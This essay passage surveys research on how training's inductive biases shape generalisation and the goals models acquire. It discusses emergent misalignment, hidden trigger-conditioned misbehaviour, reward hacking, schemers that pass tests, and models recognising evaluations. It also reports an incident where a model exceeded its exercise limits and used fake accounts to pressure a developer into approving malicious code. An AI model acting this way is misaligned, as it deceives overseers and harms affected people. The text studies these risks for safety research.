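A strong bias also makes it safe for a learner to have complex functions available. Mingard and colleagues capped the complexity of the available functions. As they raised the cap, a learner that picked evenly among functions made steadily more mistakes, but the strongly biased network hardly changed. Goldblum and colleagues found something similar for polynomials, the textbook example of overfitting. They penalised the higher powers of a high-degree polynomial more heavily than the lower ones. It then did at least as well as a low-degree polynomial when data were scarce, and at least as well as an unpenalised high-degree one when data were plentiful.

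Mingard and colleagues also separated the contribution of the data from that of the network. For each level of complexity, they multiplied two numbers:

- the probability that random weights produce a function at that level, which doesn't depend on the data
- (1 − ε)^m, the chance that a function with mistakes on a share ε of all inputs gets m random training examples right, which doesn't depend on the network

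A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has about one chance in 850 of getting 64 examples all right. Using the most accurate functions they found at each level, Mingard and colleagues could predict the main features of what gradient descent produced from both small and large starting weights.

The same pattern appeared on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, where larger starting weights led to more mistakes on new images. Replacing a quarter or half of the digits' labels with wrong ones shrank the difference between the networks.

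However, changing the size of the starting weights also changes where gradient descent begins, so part of the effect could come from the optimiser.

### Gradient descent compared with random weights

Comparing gradient descent with random sampling can show how the optimiser affects which functions a network learns. Random sampling here means setting the network's weights at random many times and keeping only the settings that fit the training data. If gradient descent finds the same functions in the same proportions, it speeds up the search but does not change which functions are likelier.

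In a simple model, the two methods agree exactly. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where w₁ and w₂ are its weights. Its only training example has both inputs equal to 1, and the right answer is 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example, such as 1 and 1, or 100 and −98. For a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first pair predicts 1 and the second predicts 100.

Because the two training inputs are equal, gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount. If it starts from zero, it ends at 1 and 1, the solution with the smallest weights. Zhang and colleagues describe this tendency toward small weights in linear models as a bias of SGD. But if gradient descent starts from 50 and −50, it ends at 51 and −49, so the tendency depends on the starting point. If both starting weights are drawn from the same bell curve centred on zero, the final weights have the same distribution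 as weights drawn at random from that curve and kept only if they fit the training data.

For real networks, only experiments can show whether the two agree. In a typical experiment in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network, each from different starting weights. The networks learned to sort data such as handwritten digits, pictures of clothes and film reviews into two classes. The researchers counted two trained networks as the same function if both gave the same label to every item in the test set, and recorded how often each function appeared.

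Random weights almost never fit a real training set, so sampling them until enough fit would take too long. Mingard and colleagues instead estimated the corresponding probabilities with a Gaussian process, a mathematical description of random networks that is exact when the layers are infinitely wide.

The probability that SGD found a given function agreed well with that function's probability under random weights. Among functions that fit the training data, the probability under random weights varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD nearly always found functions from the tiny, accurate group with the highest probabilities. Within this group, it tended to find those more probable under random weights. Variants of SGD gave similar results, though the choice of variant and the number of examples used in each step made small but measurable differences. Mingard and colleagues conclude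 that the parameter-function map, rather than any special property of SGD, is the main reason why large networks generalise.

Other experiments provide similar evidence. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite work in which plain gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step, came within a few percentage points of SGD. According to Goldblum and colleagues, Chiang and colleagues showed in 2023 that networks can generalise well without gradient-based training. Pakman and colleagues' results agree best with these findings for large training sets, where gradient training generally had less of an advantage over random weights.

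Networks can still learn functions that generalise badly, however. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Wu and colleagues used an "attack" data set to raise a standard network's error on new data from a few percent to nearly 100%. Wu and colleagues conjectured that ordinary training avoids such networks because gradient descent reaches good solutions from a much larger volume of starting weights. If so, the architecture biases training towards functions that generalise well, but suitably chosen data can override that bias.

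The evidence that the optimiser matters little also has limits. A Gaussian process describes very wide networks. Mingard and colleagues note that Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences in 2020 when they sampled networks of ordinary width. In 2025, Mingard and colleagues wrote that SGD probably helps networks learn useful features of the data, which may explain why neural networks outperform other methods on large data sets. They also expect that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser introduces. So Mingard and colleagues' 2020 result mainly explains why networks generalise at all, and it may be a poor guide to what a large language model learns over long training.

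### Does simplicity explain generalisation?

Sterkenburg and colleagues don't dispute these measurements, but they object to the usual interpretation. A theorem in the classical theory links the size of a *class* of functions to good generalisation. The newer explanations rely instead on the simplicity of the *individual* function that a network finds, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links this to generalisation. The classical guarantee applies to a small class even if every function in it is complicated. It does not apply to the curves sin(αx), which have just one adjustable number, α, but can fit too many patterns.

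Some suspect that because the word "simplicity" is familiar, people mistake a substantial assumption about the world for an accepted rule of method. The assumption is that the functions people want networks to learn are simple in the same sense as the functions networks favour.

One possible reply uses a bound that Goldblum and colleagues apply. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, a function's error on new data exceeds its error on the training data by no more than

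√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n)

where K is the length of the function's description in bits and n is the number of training examples. For a description of 10,000 bits, a million examples and a δ of 1%, this is about 6 percentage points. Goldblum and colleagues tested the bound on tables of data about matters such as advertising clicks and flight delays. They turned each row into a small image, with one pixel for each column of the table, and trained convolutional networks on the results. These networks are designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels belong together, and the tables had no such structure. The networks predicted well anyway, and the bound accounted for most of their performance.

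But this doesn't fully answer Sterkenburg and colleagues, because the bound holds for any way of assigning description lengths fixed before seeing the data. If a language described a wildly irregular function in ten bits, that function would have an even tighter guarantee, which would be useless only because the function wouldn't fit the data. A learner gets a useful guarantee when its preferences match the data, and short descriptions help because they happen to provide that match.

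In the compression results, neural networks did the compressing, so the results show directly that real labels match the functions networks learn easily. This conclusion doesn't assume that the world is simple in some absolute sense, but it may not hold for kinds of data that nobody has tried.

The functions that networks learn easily are also not always those with short programs. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, do a limited amount of calculation for each input. A rule that must be applied a million times may take only a line to write down, but a transformer cannot carry it out in a single pass. Goldblum and colleagues cite studies in which transformers failed on simple problems with a recursive structure, or learned shortcuts that generalised badly. Counting the bits in programs, as Hubinger's argument does, is therefore only a rough guide to what a network will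 learn. Mingard and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that too strong a preference for simple functions also makes complex ones hard to find when the data require them.

### How much each source contributes

Zhang and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 allow a rough comparison. The plain network in the second row is about the same size as Inception, but each of its units connects to every unit in the next layer. The third row concerns training on randomly cropped images and penalising large weights, two standard aids to generalisation.

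| Change | Accuracy on new images before the change | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels instead of true ones | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| A plain network instead of Inception | 85.75% | 52.39% |
| Inception without the two standard aids | 89.05% | 85.75% |

Replacing SGD with plain gradient descent also makes a difference of a few points at most, according to work cited by Valle Pérez and colleagues.

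These differences can't be added up, because the data and the architecture produce learning only in combination. In the seven-input experiments, the learner without a bias did not benefit from a simple target, and even a strong bias did not help on the most complex targets. The optimiser seems to matter much less to whether a network learns at all, at least in classification tasks with networks far smaller than current language models.

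All these measurements use familiar kinds of input. CIFAR-10's test photographs come from the same collection as its training photographs, and the seven-input functions have only 128 possible inputs. When Mingard and colleagues compared gradient descent with random weights in 2020, they treated networks that agreed on the test set as one function, even if the networks would have differed on other inputs. A schemer that behaved well on every test item would therefore count as the same function as a model with the intended goal, and the measured probability would be the sum of their two probabilities.

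## What experiments show about which goals training favours

Experiments can show which goals training favours when two goals earn the same reward in training but lead to different behaviour afterwards. In the coin game described earlier, the agent learned to go to the end of the level, where the coin always was during training. When Langosco and colleagues (2022) moved the coin in a few percent of the training levels, this largely restored the intended goal.

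The network's inductive bias favoured the unwanted goal here, but a small number of informative examples outweighed that bias. Counting the goals that fit the original levels would not have predicted either result, because the count is the same whichever goal the agent learns.

### Insecure code and general malice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models that already behaved well, training them further on a smaller data set of simple coding requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

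At least two lessons fit the fine-tuning data: "write insecure code" and "be a harmful assistant". Soligo and colleagues compared a narrow solution of this kind with the general one in 2026, using measures of efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the network is enough to fit the data, and stable if it survives small disturbances to the weights. They found the general solution much easier to reach, according to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

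In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also looked for a way to avoid the general solution. They fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on risky financial advice and varied the learning schedule, which sets the size of the training steps at each stage. None of the 29 schedules they tried led to a narrow solution, in which the model would fit the financial advice just as well but behave better on other subjects. In most of their experiments, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the worse it behaved elsewhere. The search covered only one model and one subject, so a narrow solution might be easier to find in other cases.

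A bias towards simple functions would explain the pattern, because "give harmful answers" is a shorter rule than "give harmful answers, but only about money". The bias that helps a network solve new addition problems may also make it more likely to behave badly on new subjects.

This doesn't settle whether the bias favours schemers, whose behaviour resembles the narrow rule but whose goal resembles the general one. The fine-tuned models also misbehaved openly in ordinary conversation, which a competent schemer would avoid.

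Some of the effect may come from forgetting rather than from a choice between two lessons. Fine-tuning can make a model lose earlier training, including its safety training, and return to the habits of the pretrained model. In one test, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a question-and-answer website. The answers that users had rated worst caused the most misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some. Across test questions, the harmlessness scores of fine-tuned models had an average correlation of about 0.3 with those of the pretrained model, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Old habits therefore explain at most a small part of why some questions produce worse answers than others.

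The exact rates of misalignment also deserve some caution. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that just making the test questions longer substantially changes the measured rates.

### Which character would give this answer?

The AI company Anthropic explains emergent misalignment in terms of the characters in a model's training text. To predict a story or a speech, a model has to predict what the people in it will do, given their beliefs and aims. *The persona selection model* calls a character that a model has learned to simulate a "persona". Pretraining leaves the model with many hypotheses about what sort of character an AI assistant is. Each example in later training raises the probability of the characters who would have given the answer in that example.

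A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the assistant is decent rather than malicious. Suppose also that a decent assistant writes insecure code by mistake one time in a hundred, and a malicious one always does. After one example of insecure code, the odds are about even. After two, they are about 100 to 1 that the assistant is malicious.

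A third character, the specialist, is decent except when writing code. Like the malicious assistant, it writes insecure code every time, so no number of such examples can change the odds between the two. If malicious characters were a hundred times as likely as specialists before fine-tuning, they still are afterwards. In this account, which of the training-compatible goals is favoured depends on a prior that comes largely from human writing, where people who sabotage others' code are rarely decent in every other respect.

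The account also fits some stranger results. Models trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if they were in the nineteenth century, for instance by claiming that the United States has 38 states. It is natural to guess that someone who uses those names lives in the nineteenth century, though few developers would expect training on bird names to have this effect.

If this is right, developers should be able to change what a model learns from an answer by changing the question. In the invented example, suppose the user asks for insecure code. A decent assistant would then write it as readily as a malicious one, so the odds would stay at 99 to 1. As expected, in experiments where models learn from the same insecure code but the prompts request it, the models do not become broadly misaligned. This technique is called inoculation prompting.

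Models that learn to reward hack on coding tasks, earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, can become misaligned more broadly. In a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that such hacks were acceptable, which changed what it learned from the same behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has since used this technique to train its production models.

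This is a problem for the strict counting argument. The model produces the same outputs and earns the same rewards with either instruction, yet it generalises differently. Anyone who predicts a model's goals only from its rewarded behaviour, by counting or otherwise, would miss the difference.

Anthropic is unsure how complete the account is. The model might be like a neutral computer running a simulation, with the assistant as a character inside it. The model's goals would then be the character's goals, and the number of other goals a mind could have would hardly matter. Alternatively, the model might have its own aims and play the assistant only as a means to them. The model would then be a schemer, and evidence about the character might not reveal it. Even on the first view, the character could be a schemer, because some characters in human writing are.

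### Good behaviour with exceptions

Emergent misalignment would be less worrying if developers could remove it with ordinary training on good behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on a mixture of the insecure code and helpful, harmless conversations. They then asked the models general questions, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The instruction made the prompt look a little like the coding examples.

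| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with the Python instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even the models whose training data were 90% insecure code looked nearly harmless on the standard test. But they had learned something broader than to write bad code and behave well in conversation, which would have fit these training mixtures perfectly. They also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code when the format resembled the bad examples.

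In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, with a poisonous ingredient in every fish recipe and none in the others. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But its answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when a user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

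Adding good examples afterwards had a similar result. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations could pass the standard test and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the code. After inoculation prompting, the instruction used in training could trigger misaligned answers, and so could instructions of a similar form with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller, but didn't disappear, when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning, as they probably do in Anthropic's own training.

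Like schemers, these models behave well on the usual tests and badly elsewhere. But a mention of fish triggers their bad behaviour, whereas a schemer would, by definition, misbehave when it judged that it could get away with it. The experiments therefore show that training can easily produce hidden exceptions to good behaviour, but they provide no example of a model behaving well as a means to a long-term goal.

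### What models read about AI

If a model's idea of an assistant comes from text, text about AI systems should affect how it behaves. A small experiment described in *The persona selection model* shows that it can. Researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin answers in German. The model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

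In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a larger scale. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most of the material about AI removed. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus invented documents, such as news articles, research papers and science fiction, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems in difficult situations, behaving badly in one model's set and well in the other's.

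The test had 4,174 questions. Each stated that the model was an AI assistant, described a situation and offered two actions. For example, the model might be designing its own successor and could make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The bad option always had an obvious practical benefit, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The invented documents covered situations like those in the 2,671 questions that came from articles and similar sources. Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks.

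| Training text | Bad option chosen, article questions | Bad option chosen, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to situations that the documents did not cover. The bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. A model guessing at random between the two options would choose the bad one half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The experiment is much better evidence that text can make a model choose well than that stories about evil machines make it choose badly.

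Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training as chat assistants, including safety training. When told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model first trained on ordinary text still chose the bad option in 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the one first trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model first trained on text about badly behaved AI ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

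The good documents were nearly as useful when they appeared only in the last tenth of this initial training, and they lowered scores on standard tests of ability by at most four percentage points. Developers could therefore add them to the training of a model that is almost finished.

A count of possible goals gives the same answer for all four models, since they had the same architecture and could have acquired the same goals. The models differed in the second ratio in the earlier formula for the odds of a schemer, which compares the average probability of one kind of goal with that of another. A 1% change in the text moved the choices by 36 percentage points. But these were small models answering multiple-choice questions. The questions measure what a model predicts an AI assistant will do, and a capable schemer would also pick the good option.

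### Weighing motives without counting them

Reward also shapes a model's motives, regardless of the text the model was trained on. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris propose a way to predict motives from both the effect of reward and the model's initial tendencies. They treat a model as a collection of patterns that influence its actions. Training strengthens a pattern if the resulting behaviour earns reward, so they consider how likely each possible motive is to produce behaviour that gets it selected.

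Training strengthens some motives only in certain circumstances. Suppose a coding model is motivated to get a high reward number in its log files. If it can edit the logs, it will do that, and training won't strengthen the motive because the edited number isn't used in training. If it can't edit them, its best plan is to pass the tests that determine the reward, and training strengthens the motive along with every other motive that leads to passing tests.

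Three kinds of motive do as well as possible in this simplified picture. Fitness-seekers are motives aimed at reward itself, or at something close to it, such as keeping their influence over the model's behaviour. Schemers are motives aimed at a later result of that influence, such as paperclips. Kludges are mixtures of smaller motives, each suited to some part of training, that together produce the highest-scoring behaviour.

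Models with the motives that developers intend usually score slightly lower, because the scoring has mistakes in it. If a few of the tests for a program are wrong, a model that wants to write good code will fail them, while a fitness-seeker will find a way to pass. Inoculation prompting reduces this disadvantage, because a model allowed to satisfy a faulty test can do so while still following instructions.

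Selection is only half of the model. The other half is a prior over motives, and Mallen and Shlegeris list several considerations that belong in it:

- Pretraining favours motives that resemble those in human text.
- Simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, since one general motive covers every situation.
- Speed favours kludges over both, and fitness-seekers over schemers, because a schemer has to work out why reward serves its real goal.
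- Disuse may turn schemers into reward-seekers, if they never do anything in training except pursue reward.
- The number of possible long-term goals favours schemers over fitness-seekers.

Counting is thus one consideration among several, and it can affect only the starting odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intended motive starts out ten times as likely as scheming, but flaws in the reward reduce its relative influence by 1% in each round of training. The two are equally likely after about 230 rounds, and scheming is ten times as likely after about 460. If training stops after 100 rounds, the intended motive is still almost four times as likely as scheming. Halving the reduction per round would roughly double the number of rounds needed for the two to become equally likely.

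Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to produce the highest-scoring behaviour possible. Many current models probably finish training without trying some of the hacks that would have raised their scores, so training never reinforces those hacks, and the models stay closer to what they learned in pretraining.

The behavioral selection model shows what evidence would be relevant, but it doesn't supply the numbers. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen adds that it leaves out how an AI model's own reflection might change its motives, and that this could be the most important influence on them. Mallen compares this to human motives, many of which come from culture rather than natural selection.

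### What developers can select for

Developers also select among finished models. They test a model before releasing it, and if they dislike the results, they change the training and try again. Mallen and Shlegeris think earlier discussions paid too little attention to this second round of selection, which can select against motives that training rewarded.

One example is an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A model that cares only about reward reveals this by taking the offer, while a schemer refuses because it needs to be released to achieve its goal.

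Suppose developers could produce a hundred models, of which 60 have the intended motives, 30 seek reward and 10 are schemers. Their tests catch 90% of the reward-seekers and 10% of the schemers, and reject none of the models with the intended motives. That leaves 60 models with the intended motives, 3 reward-seekers and 9 schemers. The tests are worth running because they raise the share of models with the intended motives from 60% to 83%, but they also raise the share of schemers from 10% to 12.5%.

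A test changes the odds between two goals only if models with those goals have different chances of passing it. If schemers always passed, there would still be six intended models for every schemer, however many tests the developers ran. Researchers could select against overfitting because it raises the test error, but two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every test have the same test error. Similarly, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about people's preferences implies that several goals remain possible even when an observer knows all of a person's behaviour.

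Real schemers would not always pass tests. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a schemer has to recognise which situations are tests, and that it may mistake a trap for a real opportunity and attack, or give itself away in another way. Developers can also look inside the network, where a model has less control over what they find. These methods are useful to the extent that they produce different results for models with different goals.

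Using the tests for training can make them less useful. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes, it may learn to behave well whenever it recognises a test. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### How far current tests reach

On 4 August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported misconduct by a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network and had deliberately left the model's internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in 9 of 43 attempts, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case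 in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

Tests can evidently detect some kinds of misconduct, but the behaviour doesn't reveal the goal behind it. A model that cared only about completing the exercise might behave the same way as one with a longer-term aim, and the two would probably act differently in other situations.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, argues that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". The argument is based on experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to cause trouble, the details of how the company trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests, not on a count of possible goals. Anthropic claims only that the expected harm is low from misalignment that appears in certain contexts, the kind that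 Dubiński and colleagues produced. The report lists among its limitations that such misalignment may be harder to find than expected.

Several of these parts could fail together. If models behave well because they recognise tests, the good record of earlier models and the good results of current ones are both weaker evidence than they seem.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not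 confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly brief and relied on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is fairly safe whatever its goals are, so its safety is little evidence about which goals training favours. This reason for reassurance will weaken as models become more capable.

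Anthropic and AISI also found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagree about why. One explanation is that training has improved, which would mean developers have learned to make good motives more likely, much as earlier researchers learned to avoid overfitting. The other is that newer models are better at recognising tests, in which case some of the improvement may disappear when a model believes its actions have real consequences.

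Anthropic has measured how often its models seem to recognise tests. An investigator with tools for reading a network's internal states reviews each test conversation, and a second model scores how far awareness of being tested influenced the tested model's behaviour. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means that the awareness affected a particular choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports such scores in 32% of conversations for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

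These figures don't show that the models behave worse when they think nobody is testing them. Awareness of a test could make a model more careful, or more reckless because it believes nothing is at stake. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect for Mythos 5.2. Without that estimate, we can't tell from the test results how much of the newer models' good behaviour comes from better motives.
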